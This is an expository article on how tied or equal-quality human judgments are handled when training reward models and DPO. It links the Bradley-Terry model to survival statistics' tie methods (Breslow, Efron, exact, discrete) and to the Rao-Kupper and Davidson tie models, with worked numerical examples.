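# Ties and equal-quality judgments in reward model training

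## How comparisons become rewards, and why ties do not fit

Developers train chat models partly on comparisons, in which a person reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. Developers use a statistical model to turn many thousands of these judgments into a rule that gives any response a numerical reward, and the language model then learns to produce responses that earn high rewards. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Its usual statistical model is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, in which one response or the other must win. But people often find two responses equally good. A tie is a judgment that the two are equally good, or that the judge can state no preference between them. How developers handle ties affects the size of the learned rewards and how much of the annotators' work influences the language model.

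HH-RLHF, a dataset of comparisons from the AI company Anthropic, contains a pair of responses that are probably tied. A user wants help setting up an outdoor running routine to get in shape. One response asks what kind of running interests the user; the other says "Sure" and asks what kind of program the user is looking for. The dataset marks the first response as better. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) prints this pair with an estimate of the gap between the two responses, taken from an earlier study that trained ten reward models on the dataset. The gap averages 0.0027, with a standard deviation of 0.22 across the ten models, so some models must have scored the first response higher and others the second. The tie is an inference from these models, since no annotator called the pair a tie.

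### From a comparison to a reward

A record in the training data holds a prompt, two responses and a label that says which response won. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, describes the common way to build a reward model from such records. The developer takes a language model and adds a small layer that reads its internal state at the end of the text and puts out a single number, the reward r. Both responses get a reward, and the reward of one minus the reward of the other is the reward difference, Δ. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that response A beats response B is

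P(A beats B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = σ(Δ), where σ(Δ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ)).

σ is the logistic function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Only the difference between the two rewards matters, so adding 10 to both changes nothing.

Training adjusts the rewards to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. For a single record, this means minimizing the log loss, −log σ(Δ), where Δ is the winner's reward minus the loser's. (Logarithms are natural throughout.) If A currently has a reward of 1.2 and B a reward of 0.4, A leads by 0.8 and the model gives it a 69% chance of winning. The loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37, if the annotator chose A, and −log 0.31, or 1.17, if the annotator chose B. The label also determines how strongly the record affects the rewards. The slope of the loss has a magnitude of 0.31 for the expected label, A, which widens A's lead, and 0.69 for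 the surprising label, B, which narrows it.

Training on a single record would keep increasing Δ, because the loss for a win keeps falling as Δ grows. Labels favoring the other response limit this increase. If 100 people compare A with B and 69 choose A, the total loss is smallest where σ(Δ) = 0.69, which is at Δ = 0.8. If 90 choose A, it is smallest at Δ = 2.2. Real datasets seldom have 100 labels for one pair, so the network has to pool what it learns from similar pairs, but the rate of disagreement still determines the size of the reward differences. The reward scale is the size of the learned reward differences relative to the true ones, regardless of their order. Any treatment of ties that changes the apparent rate of disagreement will also change this scale.

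### Direct preference optimization

In the classic procedure a second stage puts the rewards to use. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the language model, the reference model, and trains the live copy to earn high rewards without straying too far from the frozen one. The quantity to maximise is the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, where β is the weight on staying close to the reference model. The KL divergence measures how far the trained model's output distribution, π, has moved from the reference model's, π_ref:

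KL(π ‖ π_ref) = the average of log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] over responses y that the trained model gives to prompt x.

The divergence is zero when the trained model gives every response the same probability as the reference model does. If only two responses were possible, and the reference model gave each 50% while the trained model gave them 80% and 20%, it would be 0.8 log 1.6 + 0.2 log 0.4, or about 0.19.

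The best model under this objective gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) · e^(r/β), so the odds between two responses are the reference model's odds multiplied by e^(Δ/β), where Δ is the difference in their rewards. A reward difference of 0.14 shifts a pair from 50–50 to 80–20 at β = 0.1, while the same shift at β = 0.5 takes a difference of 0.69. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so the reward scale matters even when a reward model ranks all responses correctly.

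Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, turned the formula around. If rewards determine the best model, then a model also implies the rewards for which it would be the best one. Solving for r gives β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] plus a term that depends only on the prompt, and that term cancels when one subtracts the reward of one response from that of another. What remains is the reward margin:

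d = β log [π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log [π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)],

where y_w is the winner and y_l the loser. Direct preference optimization (DPO) puts d in the place of Δ and minimises −log σ(d). It needs no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning, and many developers have adopted it, among them Meta for its Llama 3 models. Suppose that β is 0.1, and that training has raised the log-probability of the winner by 2 and lowered that of the loser by 2, both relative to the reference model. The margin is then 0.1 × 4 = 0.4, the implied chance of a win is 60%, and the loss is 0.51. When training starts from the reference model itself, as it normally does, every pair has a margin of zero and a loss of log 2, or 0.69.

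### No room for a third outcome

The two win probabilities, σ(Δ) and σ(−Δ), add up to one for any Δ, so the probability of an "equal" judgment is zero. When two responses have identical rewards, each gets 50%, which means the model predicts that half of all judges will choose one and half the other. A tied record would add the logarithm of zero, minus infinity, to the log-likelihood for every possible set of rewards, so it could not help fit them.

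A 50% forecast also cannot represent a tie. Bradley-Terry gives Δ = 0 both when half the annotators strongly prefer A and half strongly prefer B, and when no annotator has a preference.

A pair can also affect training strongly when its reward difference is near zero. Suppose the running-routine pair is labeled as a win for the response that the dataset marks as better. At Δ = 0.0027, the model gives that response a 50.07% chance of winning, and the slope of the loss is just under 0.5, compared with 0.31 for the expected win at Δ = 0.8. The label on a nearly tied pair thus moves the rewards more than a label that confirms a clear difference. In DPO, the margin between two equally good responses starts at zero, where it should stay, but labeling either one as the winner moves it away from zero. *Reward Lightning* (2026), which trains a reward model for generated video, notes that plain Bradley-Terry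 often gives tied pairs sizeable reward differences.

People often report ties when they can. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that draws made up roughly 30–40% of the votes in each of three datasets from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare the answers of two anonymous models.

### Four treatments

Dropping ties means removing tied pairs before training. Llama 3's developers, quoted in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024), trained with DPO on pairs in which one response was "significantly better or better" and discarded samples with similar responses.

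A developer who splits ties keeps each tied pair and counts it as half a win for each response. The developer can either label the pair one half or flip a coin and record the result as an ordinary win. Chatbot Arena's online Bradley-Terry ratings use the one-half label. Tang and colleagues describe a draw there as triggering a win update and a loss update at once.

A forced choice keeps ties out of the data because the annotator must name a winner. Rating scales with an even number of points do this too. Lambert contrasts a five-point scale that has "Tie" in the middle with the eight-point scale of Anthropic's early work, which has no midpoint. Lambert adds that ratings on the eight-point scale were still reduced to a win or loss for training. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes forced choice as the general practice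 in alignment data.

Modelling ties means replacing Bradley-Terry with a likelihood that covers wins, losses and ties. In the Rao-Kupper model, the judge reports a tie when the perceived difference falls below a threshold, and in the Davidson model, the probability of a tie is proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities. Both add a parameter that sets how common ties are.

The half label and the coin flip have the same effect on average. Suppose the annotator called the pair with Δ = 0.8 a tie. Under a half label, the loss is the average of the two possible losses, (0.37 + 1.17) / 2 = 0.77, and its slope always pulls Δ toward zero with a strength of 0.19. Under a coin flip, the record either pushes Δ away from zero with a strength of 0.31 or pulls it back with a strength of 0.69, which averages to the same pull of 0.19. But each flip records an arbitrary winner, and a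 network large enough to memorise individual pairs can learn that result as if it reflected a real difference between the responses.

When annotators see no difference between two responses but must choose one, their choices are equivalent to coin flips only if they pick at random. Liu and colleagues explicitly assume that they do. An annotator who chose the longer response whenever they were unsure would add a consistent preference for length to the data instead of random noise.

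### Three things a tie may report

The word "tie" covers at least three different states of mind, and they have different consequences for rewards.

The annotator may judge the two responses equal in quality. Philosophers call this indifference, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* lists "equal in value to" beside "better" as one of the two fundamental comparative concepts. In terms of rewards, Δ is exactly zero. If A equals B in quality and B equals C, then A should also equal C.

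A tie can also mean that a difference exists but is too small to notice. The encyclopedia illustrates this with a thousand cups of coffee, the first without sugar and each of the others with one grain more than the cup before it. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, but someone who likes coffee unsweetened clearly prefers the first cup to the last. If each grain lowers the reward by 0.005, Bradley-Terry gives a cup a 50.1% chance of being preferred to the next one, and the first cup a 99.3% chance of being preferred to the last. A method that treated all 999 ties between neighbours as exact equality would give every cup the same reward. Rao and Kupper had such judges in mind, people whose "sense of perception is not sharp enough" (as quoted by Chen and colleagues). For these judges, a tie means only that Δ lies in a band around zero.

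An annotator may also be unable to compare the responses. Sometimes the annotator lacks knowledge or has not reflected enough, as with two proofs they cannot check, and more work would bring out a preference. In other cases, no amount of work would. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) gives the example of choosing between studying to become a lawyer and studying to become a philosopher, where neither option seems at least as good as the other. Another pair that Liu and colleagues print might be of this type. The user asks about the meaning and themes of *Oliver Twist*; one response lists themes and the other offers a loose paragraph on poverty and homelessness. The mean reward difference is 0.0, but the difference varies more across the ten models than it does for the running routine, with a standard deviation of 0.36. An annotator could find the list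 more exact and the paragraph easier to follow, and have no fixed rate for trading one quality against the other. Bradley-Terry places every response on one common scale, so no single Δ would describe that judgment.

Philosophers use the small-improvement test to distinguish equality from an inability to compare, and *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) applies it to AI. The test starts with a judge who has no preference between A and B, then improves A slightly to A+, which the judge prefers to A. If A and B were equal, the judge must now prefer A+ to B, so a continued lack of preference shows that they were not equal. The test is less decisive for annotators with limited perception. If a judge notices only differences of at least 1, and the true values are 0 for A, 0.9 for B and 1.1 for A+, the judge will prefer A+ to A but have no preference between B and either of them, even though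 all three have definite values on one scale.

A single "tie" button records indifference, uncertainty and incommensurability as the same answer. The label may also affect the answers, because "tie" suggests equality, whereas "can't tell" also fits an annotator who sees no difference or cannot weigh the two responses. *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) includes "can't tell" as an option in its classification of comparison interfaces. Wang considers adding a separate option for incommensurable responses but doubts that it would work at scale, because respondents would need conceptual training to tell incommensurability apart from indifference and uncertainty.

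Several kinds of evidence bear on the choice among the four treatments. Mathematics can show exactly how each treatment affects rewards, provided that annotators behave as the equations assume. Part of that mathematics comes from survival statistics. The Cox model, a regression for times to events such as death, has a likelihood of the same form as the ranking version of Bradley-Terry, and ties occur whenever two deaths have the same recorded date. In simulations, researchers choose the true rewards, so they can measure how far each treatment's estimates are from them. Published pipelines and datasets document what developers do, but not whether it works. Studies of annotators and voters can reveal what people mean when they report a tie. Training experiments are needed to test whether the choice of treatment matters in a large network, although researchers don't know the true rewards in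 those experiments.

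## Mathematics: tied event times in survival statistics

Survival statistics studies the time until an event, such as a patient's death or a machine's failure. Statisticians have debated for more than fifty years how to handle tied event times, and their results apply to preference data because the two fields use the same likelihood.

### The Cox model

The standard regression in the field comes from Cox (1972), in *Regression Models and Life-Tables*. It describes each subject's hazard, which is the rate at which the event happens at time t to subjects who have not yet had it:

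hazard of subject i at time t = h₀(t) · w_i, where w_i = e^(r_i).

Here h₀(t) is a baseline rate that all subjects share, and w_i is the subject's weight. The score r_i depends on characteristics such as age or treatment. A patient with weight 2 dies at twice the rate of a patient with weight 1 at every moment, a property statisticians call proportional hazards. The baseline rate can rise, fall or drop to zero for weeks.

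Cox wanted to estimate the weights without assuming anything about the baseline rate. The solution was to look only at the moments when someone dies, and to work out how probable it was that this particular person would be the one. The candidates are the risk set, the subjects who have not yet had the event at that time. If exactly one of them dies, the probability that it is subject i is

h₀(t) · w_i / (sum of h₀(t) · w_j over the risk set) = w_i / (sum of w_j over the risk set).

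The baseline rate cancels in each fraction. Multiplying the fractions over all the deaths gives the partial likelihood. It depends on the order of the deaths but not on the time between them, so doubling every survival time would leave it unchanged.

Four patients, A, B, C and D, have weights 4, 2, 1 and 1. The weights add up to 8, so A has a 4/8 chance of dying first. If A dies first, the remaining weights add up to 4, so B has a 2/4 chance of dying next. The probability that A dies first and B second is 4/8 × 2/4 = 0.25.

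Cox argued that periods without deaths carry no information about the weights, because the baseline rate might have been zero then. The same reasoning explains why some ties carry no information.

### From deaths to rankings

The Plackett-Luce model describes a judge who picks the best response from the whole set, then the best of those that remain, and so on. At each step, a response's probability of being picked is its weight e^r divided by the total weight of the responses still available. This is the partial likelihood with responses in place of patients, rewards in place of scores, and being picked in place of dying. A response that ranks high corresponds to a patient who dies early. With only two responses there is a single step, and the formula becomes

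w_A / (w_A + w_B) = σ(r_A − r_B),

which is the Bradley-Terry model.

In the discussion printed with Cox's paper, F. Downton applied the method to paired comparisons and then to rankings of treatments "in order of preference". Downton's example ranked four drugs by their effect on eyesight, using results from five people. Downton expected the approach to extend to ties, though the algebra might be messier.

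Allison and Christakis (1994), in *Logit Models for Sets of Ranked Items*, made the link practical by pointing out that researchers could fit rankings with the survival software they already had. The analyst creates one record for each item a respondent ranked, enters the rank as the survival time, and stratifies by respondent. Each respondent's items then form a separate risk set, so the program never compares items from different respondents' lists. For reward data, each comparison would be its own stratum, containing two responses to one prompt.

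Nagpal (2025), in *Preference Models assume Proportional Hazards of Utilities*, shows that the Cox and Plackett-Luce likelihoods match, and that DPO uses the same likelihood with its implied rewards as the scores. Reward models and DPO therefore share the Cox model's assumption of proportional hazards. Nagpal argues that this assumption is likely to fail on polarizing subjects, where groups of annotators want different things, and that the trained model will then estimate their preferences incorrectly.

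Nagpal did not discuss ties, but the paper's example of a utility, a five-point rating, would produce many of them. The denominator of the printed formula includes every item whose utility is at least as high as the current item's, so two items with the same rating would each appear in the other's denominator. This is the method named after Norman Breslow, one of the four ways survival statisticians handle ties.

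### Four likelihoods for a tied pair of deaths

Suppose a hospital records that A and B both died on Tuesday, while C and D were still alive on Wednesday. The partial likelihood depends on the order of deaths, but the records don't show whether A or B died first. There are four common ways to handle such a tie.

The exact method assumes that one patient did die before the other and that the record has lost the order. Either A died first or B did, and the two possibilities exclude each other, so their probabilities add:

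4/8 × 2/4 + 2/8 × 4/6 = 0.250 + 0.167 = 0.417.

This is the probability that A and B are the first two to die, in either order. The sum has one term for every order of the tied deaths, so it has two terms for two deaths, 120 for five and more than 3.6 million for ten.

Breslow's method avoids the sum by using the full risk set for both deaths, as if the first patient to die were still a candidate for the second death:

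(4 × 2) / (8 × 8) = 0.125.

The second denominator is too large because one of the two patients has already left the risk set. In the lecture notes *Tied survival times; estimation of survival probabilities*, Breheny calls the method the least accurate of the approximations and very easy to work with.

Bradley Efron's method corrects the denominator roughly. Either A, with weight 4, or B, with weight 2, has left the risk set before the second death, so Efron subtracts their average weight of 3:

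(4 × 2) / (8 × 5) = 0.20.

The discrete method is Cox's own proposal for data with many ties. It suits events that have no order, such as tumor growth that doctors can find only at scheduled check-ups. A subject's weight multiplies the odds of the event at each check-up. Given that exactly two of the four patients had the event, the method computes the probability that they were A and B. Each pair's probability is proportional to the product of its two patients' weights. The products are 8 for A and B, 4 for A and C, 4 for A and D, 2 for B and C, 2 for B and D, and 1 for C and D, so the likelihood is 8/21 = 0.381.

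Breslow's and Efron's formulas each approximate the probability of a single order, while the exact method adds the probabilities of two orders. Doubling the approximations makes them comparable to the exact sum of 0.417, giving 0.25 for Breslow and 0.40 for Efron. The doubling does not affect the estimated weights, because multiplying a likelihood by a constant does not change where it is highest.

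The estimates depend on how each likelihood changes with the scores. The table gives the slope of each log-likelihood with respect to each patient's score, at the current weights. A positive slope means that raising the score slightly would make the record more likely.

| Method | Likelihood | Slope for A | Slope for B | Slope for C and for D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breslow | 0.125 | 0.00 | 0.50 | −0.25 |
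| Efron | 0.200 | 0.10 | 0.55 | −0.33 |
| Exact | 0.417 | 0.23 | 0.45 | −0.34 |
| Discrete | 0.381 | 0.24 | 0.43 | −0.33 |

All four methods push the tied pair up and the survivors down, but Breslow's does so less strongly. The slopes for A and B add up to 0.50 under Breslow's method and 0.68 under the exact method. Breslow's method also closes the gap between A and B faster, because B's slope exceeds A's by 0.50, compared with 0.22 under the exact method. Under the exact method, B gets the larger push only because its early death was more surprising than A's. Efron's method is close to the exact method in how strongly it separates the pair from the survivors, but it draws A and B together almost as strongly as Breslow's.

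Real rankings show the same compression. Allison and Christakis analyzed a survey in which physicians ranked eight life-sustaining therapies by how likely they were to withdraw them, with ties allowed. Of the 413 physicians analyzed, 203 tied at least two therapies. With antibiotics fixed at zero, the exact method's estimated scores ran from 0.99 for blood products to −1.14 for intravenous fluids. The standard deviation of the eight scores was 0.76 under the exact method and 0.60 under Breslow's, about a fifth less, and Efron's results fell roughly midway. Breslow's method changed the order of the therapies only by reversing two adjacent pairs, neither of which differed significantly in the exact analysis. The physicians' true scores are unknown, so the survey cannot show which method gets the scale right.

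In medicine, the choice of formula often makes little difference. In the 1972 discussion, Richard Peto called Cox's handling of ties unsatisfactory and wrote down both the exact formula and a "rough" one, which equals Breslow's up to a constant. But he thought it "a matter of indifference" which one a researcher used, because the formulas differed by far less than the random variation in the data. His view is reasonable when a few patients out of many die on the same day. If the risk set held 98 patients of weight 1 besides A and B, the slope for A would be 0.92 under Breslow and 0.94 under the exact method. Breslow's approximation gets worse as the tied subjects make up more of the risk set, and in a tied comparison of two responses, those two responses are the entire risk set.

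### When both responses are tied

Let p = σ(Δ) be the probability that response A beats response B, and suppose that the annotator calls them equal. Under the exact method, A comes first with probability p and B then follows with certainty, or B comes first with probability 1 − p and A follows with certainty. The likelihood is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 1 = 1.

The discrete method gives the same answer. If the only two responses tie for first place, only one pair is possible, so the likelihood is w_A w_B / (w_A w_B) = 1.

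When a tied pair's likelihood is 1 for every Δ, its logarithm and slope are both zero, so the pair has no effect on training. Dropping the pair is therefore equivalent to using the exact or the discrete method.

For a tied pair, Breslow's method gives the likelihood w_A w_B / (w_A + w_B)², which equals p(1 − p). Efron's method subtracts the average of the two weights, which is half their total, from the second denominator and gives 2p(1 − p). The constant factor of 2 doesn't affect training, so the two methods are equivalent for pairs. Both likelihoods are highest at p = 0.5, where the reward difference Δ is zero, so both methods pull Δ toward zero.

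Splitting ties does the same at half the strength. With a label of one half, the loss is

−½ log p − ½ log(1 − p) = −½ log [p(1 − p)],

exactly half of Breslow's loss. At Δ = 0.8 Breslow's method pulls the difference toward zero with a strength of 0.38, twice the half label's 0.19. A developer who entered each tie in the dataset twice, once as a win for A and once as a win for B, would be using Breslow's method without knowing it.

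The weight affects the result. Suppose 100 people compare A with B, and 60 prefer A, 20 prefer B and 20 report a tie.

- Dropping the ties leaves 60 wins out of 80, or 75%, and the fitted reward difference is 1.10.
- Splitting them gives A 70 wins out of 100, and the difference is 0.85.
- Breslow's method gives A 80 wins out of 120, or 67%, and the difference is 0.69.

The exact method's result also holds for longer lists. Allison and Christakis state that a respondent who ranks every item the same has a likelihood of 1 and "contributes no information about the parameters". They excluded 53 physicians from their analysis for this reason.

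### A lost order or a finding of closeness

Whether a tied pair should be ignored depends on how the tie arose. The exact method assumes that tied events have a true order that is unknown. This is plainly true of deaths, where one patient died before the other but the hospital rounded both times to the same day, so the record doesn't show the order. Allison and Christakis make the same assumption about rankings. They say a respondent who ties two items "really has a preference ordering", but the analyst does not know what it is.

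An annotator's tie can differ from a tied event time, because the annotator has read both responses and may mean that they are about equally good. Such a tie is evidence about the size of the reward difference Δ. Suppose a reward model has Δ = 5 for a pair, which gives A a 99.3% chance of winning, and a careful annotator calls the pair a tie. If the annotator does mean that the responses are about equally good, the tie is strong evidence that the reward model is wrong. The exact method gives this tie a slope of zero, the same as for a tie between responses with identical rewards. Breslow's method gives it a slope of magnitude 0.99, which pulls Δ down.

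The physician survey contained explicit reports of this kind. Instead of ranking the therapies, respondents could tick one box if they would not withdraw any of them, or another if they considered them all "equally easy or difficult to withdraw". Allison and Christakis treated a tick in either box as a tie among all eight items, and these physicians were among the 53 they excluded. A tick in the second box suggests that the therapies' scores were close together, at least for that physician, but the likelihood had no way to use this information.

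The discrete method does not assume a hidden order among tied items. Allison and Christakis mention it in a footnote as an option for respondents who truly have no preference between tied items, but they set it aside because it does not follow from their model of choice. It would not have helped with these physicians, because Cox's formula takes the number of tied events as given and computes only which subjects they happened to. When both responses in a pair share first place, that leaves nothing to predict.

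To learn from a tie that two responses are close, a model has to treat the tie as one of three possible outcomes. The probabilities of a win, a loss and a tie must add up to one for every Δ, and the probability of a tie must fall as the responses move apart. None of the four methods provides such probabilities. Breslow's formula has the right shape, because p(1 − p) is largest at Δ = 0, and it is the limit of a threshold model as the threshold shrinks to zero. But p(1 − p) can't be the probability of a tie alongside p for a win and 1 − p for a loss, because at Δ = 0 the three would be 0.25, 0.5 and 0.5, which add up to 1.25. Splitting therefore treats ties as evidence of closeness without modeling how often close responses tie.

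The manual for Stata's *cmrologit*, a command that fits Plackett-Luce models and uses the exact method by default, assumes that a respondent who reports a tie has a strict order of preference. It says that, from a psychometric point of view, it may be more appropriate to assume also that the tied items differ by less than some threshold, but that this model would be harder to compute. *Efficient Bayesian Inference in the Cox Model via Rank-Ordered Likelihood* (Ohigashi, Orihara and Sugasawa, 2026) includes a geometric version of Plackett-Luce that gives ties their own probability.

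To learn about Δ from ties, a model must assume that different pairs of responses share a rule for ties, such as one threshold that applies to all judgments. The Cox model avoids this kind of assumption. If every pair instead had its own tendency to produce ties, because some prompts are harder to judge or some annotators were tired, a tie would be evidence only of that tendency, not of Δ, just as a month without deaths may reflect only a low baseline rate.

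Whether to ignore a tie or treat it as evidence of similar quality depends on why the annotator could not choose. If an annotator cannot check either of two proofs, the tie is no evidence about their relative quality, and ignoring it is correct. But if a coffee taster cannot tell two cups apart, the difference between them is small, and discarding the tie loses that information.

### Ties inside longer rankings

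A list in which only some of the responses are tied still provides information, even under the exact method. Suppose that an annotator sorts four responses into two good ones, A and B, and two bad ones, C and D, without ranking the responses within either group. With weights of 4, 2, 1 and 1, the likelihood is 0.417, as it was for the two deaths. The annotator has not ordered A and B, but has ranked each of them above both C and D, which settles four of the six possible pairs.

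*Estimating Preferences from Coarse Rankings* (Albagli, 2026) proves that a group of tied items with nothing ranked below it always contributes a factor of exactly 1. Some member of the group must be picked next, so the probabilities of the possible next picks add up to 1, and the same is true at every later step. In the example, C and D form such a group, so their tie adds nothing. A tied pair of responses is the smallest such group and makes up the whole list, so it also contributes a factor of 1.

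A tied group above at least one other item does carry information, so three responses are enough for a tie to matter. With four responses, there are several possibilities:

- If A comes first and the other three are tied, the record shows only that A beat each of them.
- If A comes first, B and C are tied, and D comes last, the record settles every pair except B and C.
- If A, B and C are tied above D, the record shows that each of them beat D.

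Albagli assumes that ties come from a survey's design, not from respondents' indifference. A survey that asks people for their three most important issues from a long list leaves those three tied at the top and the rest tied at the bottom. The assumption is sound in this case because respondents were never asked to rank the three. The same is true when a developer asks annotators to pick the best two of four responses, so the developer can use the exact method with confidence. If annotators could have ranked all four and chose to report ties, the method still correctly uses the four pairs that compare a top response with a bottom one, but it ignores any similarity in quality between responses in the same group.

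Breaking the list into separate pairs is a common shortcut, but it gives a different answer from the exact method. If a developer drops the two tied pairs and treats the other four as independent Bradley-Terry comparisons, their joint probability is 4/5 × 4/5 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 0.284, compared with 0.417 under the exact method. The four comparisons are not independent, because if the annotator overrated A on this reading, the same error helped A against both C and D. Treating them as independent counts some of the evidence more than once, so it pushes A and B upward with a combined slope of 1.07, compared with 0.68 under the exact method.

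Analysts can also create ties on purpose. Respondents may rank their favorites carefully and the rest carelessly. Allison and Christakis suggest that an analyst who finds signs of this can treat all ranks below some point as tied, which removes them from the likelihood. In their own data, the upper and lower ranks gave significantly different scores, but they saw little sign that the lower ranks were mostly noise. They warned that turning lower ranks into ties can waste a substantial amount of information.

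### Efficient estimation with ties

Theorists took decades to work out which way of handling ties uses the data best when risk sets are large. An estimator is efficient if, in large samples, no other well-behaved estimator under the same assumptions has a smaller variance. Cox called the efficiency of his method "a major outstanding problem" in 1972. Statisticians solved it by 1983 for continuous times, where ties cannot happen, but the theory was much less developed for data that mix tied and untied events.

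*Semiparametric efficient estimation of the Cox regression coefficient* (Baer, 2026) fills much of this gap. Baer's model allows events at any time and ties on a limited number of dates, as when patients die on any day and doctors detect some tumors at scheduled visits. It uses ordinary hazards between those dates and odds on the dates themselves. Under these conditions, Baer proves that Cox's discrete likelihood gives an efficient estimator, meaning that no other method can use the data better in large samples without further assumptions about the baseline rate.

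The term "exact" refers to two different methods. Baer and the survival package for R, a programming language for statistics, use it for the discrete method, which sums over possible sets of subjects. The statistics programs Stata and SAS use it for the method that sums over possible orders. The two methods agree on a tied pair of responses, but they gave 0.381 and 0.417 for the four patients.

Baer also derives an estimator that needs less computation and has the same large-sample variance. For each date with ties, it sets the baseline odds so that the predicted number of events equals the observed number, then compares the subjects who had the event with those predicted to have it. When a fixed share of a risk set is tied, the computation grows in proportion to the size of the risk set, whereas for Cox's version it grows with the square. In simulations with 500 subjects, the two estimators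 gave nearly identical results. Efron's approximation did about as well, except when more than half of the events fell on the shared dates, where it did worse. In data from 4,069 patients with advanced gastric cancer, ties were frequent because most of the events were disease progressions, which doctors had generally found at scheduled assessments. Many patients were still at risk at each assessment, so the ties made almost no difference, and all three methods estimated the effect of chemotherapy at between −0.223 and −0.224.

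The proof depends on the model, and Baer describes other models under which other treatments would be better. If ties come only from rounding that becomes finer as the data grow, Breslow's method may be efficient. If the events on the shared dates follow a pattern unrelated to the events at other times, Baer's preliminary work suggests that the best method is to discard the ties and apply the ordinary Cox estimator to the rest.

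The theorem does not cover preference data, because it concerns a single risk set that grows with the sample, whereas a reward dataset consists of many risk sets of two. The discrete likelihood of a tie in each of these sets is 1, so the estimator that Baer proved efficient for patients would drop every tied pair. This would lose no information if ties were unrelated to reward differences. But if annotators report ties more often when responses are close, and follow a similar rule from pair to pair, the dropped pairs contain information that a likelihood with three outcomes could recover.

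## Mathematics: models that give ties a probability

In both the Rao-Kupper model (1967) and the Davidson model (1970), a reported tie is evidence that the reward difference Δ is small. But their assumptions differ, and fitting them to the same wins, losses and ties can give different rewards.

### The Rao-Kupper model

Bradley-Terry can describe a judge with imperfect perception. The judge perceives the true difference Δ plus a random error, then picks A if the result is positive and B if it is negative. If the errors follow a logistic distribution, which resembles a normal distribution with heavier tails, the judge picks A with probability σ(Δ).

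Rao and Kupper kept the random error but added what they called a "threshold of sensory perception", as Chen and colleagues recount. The judge picks A only if the perceived difference is above log θ, picks B only if it is below −log θ, and otherwise reports a tie. This gives

P(A wins) = σ(Δ − log θ)

P(B wins) = σ(−Δ − log θ)

P(tie) = 1 − P(A wins) − P(B wins) = (θ² − 1) · P(A wins) · P(B wins).

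In terms of the weights w = e^r, A wins with probability w_A / (w_A + θw_B), and B wins with probability w_B / (w_B + θw_A). Each formula is the Bradley-Terry probability with the opponent's weight multiplied by θ. If θ = 1, the thresholds coincide and the model becomes Bradley-Terry. If the responses are equal, each wins with probability 1/(1 + θ) and they tie with probability (θ − 1)/(θ + 1), which is one half when θ = 3.

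When θ is fixed, the factor θ² − 1 in the last formula does not affect the fitted rewards, so a tie counts as one full win for each response, with the handicap applied to both wins. As θ approaches 1, the handicap disappears, which leaves Breslow's method.

### The Davidson model

Davidson began with the choice axiom of the psychologist R. Duncan Luce. It implies that the odds between two options stay the same when other options become available. A tie button may take votes from both responses, but it should leave the ratio of their wins unchanged:

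P(A wins) / P(B wins) = w_A / w_B = e^Δ.

Davidson's second rule makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities:

P(tie) = 2ν · √(P(A wins) · P(B wins)).

These rules determine the model. By the first, the win probabilities are k·w_A and k·w_B for some number k. By the second, the tie probability is 2νk·√(w_A w_B). The three must add up to one, so

P(A wins) = w_A / (w_A + w_B + 2ν√(w_A w_B))

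P(tie) = 2ν√(w_A w_B) / (w_A + w_B + 2ν√(w_A w_B)),

and the probability that B wins has w_B on top.

The geometric mean makes unequal responses tie less often, because it falls relative to the ordinary average as the weights move apart. If ties were instead proportional to the ordinary average of the two win probabilities, the tie probability would be the same for every Δ, and ties would carry no information about rewards.

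For equal responses, the tie probability is ν/(1 + ν), which is one half at ν = 1. *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (2022) therefore interprets ν as the odds of a tie between evenly matched players. *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* (Firth, Kosmidis and Turner, 2019), among others, writes a single parameter, δ, where the formula above has 2ν, so equal items tie with probability δ/(2 + δ). At a parameter value of 1, equal items then tie 33% of the time instead of 50%, so anyone copying a value from one text to another needs to check which form each text uses.

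### How the two models differ

The table compares the models at settings where equal responses tie half the time. Some rows do not add up to exactly one because of rounding.

| Model | Δ | A wins | Tie | B wins | A's wins per win for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rao-Kupper, θ = 3 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 1.00 |
| Rao-Kupper, θ = 3 | 1 | 0.475 | 0.415 | 0.109 | 4.35 |
| Rao-Kupper, θ = 3 | 2 | 0.711 | 0.246 | 0.043 | 16.5 |
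| Davidson, ν = 1 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 1.00 |
| Davidson, ν = 1 | 1 | 0.387 | 0.470 | 0.143 | 2.72 |
| Davidson, ν = 1 | 2 | 0.534 | 0.393 | 0.072 | 7.39 |

Davidson's model preserves the Bradley-Terry ratio of wins, e^Δ, for any ν, but the Rao-Kupper model does not. Its threshold turns a larger share of the weaker response's wins into ties, because the weaker response wins only when the judge misperceives quality, and seldom by a wide margin.

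A tie also has a stronger effect in the Rao-Kupper model. At Δ = 2, it pulls the difference toward zero with a strength of 0.67, compared with 0.23 in Davidson's model. The maximum strength is 1 in the Rao-Kupper model and 0.5 in Davidson's.

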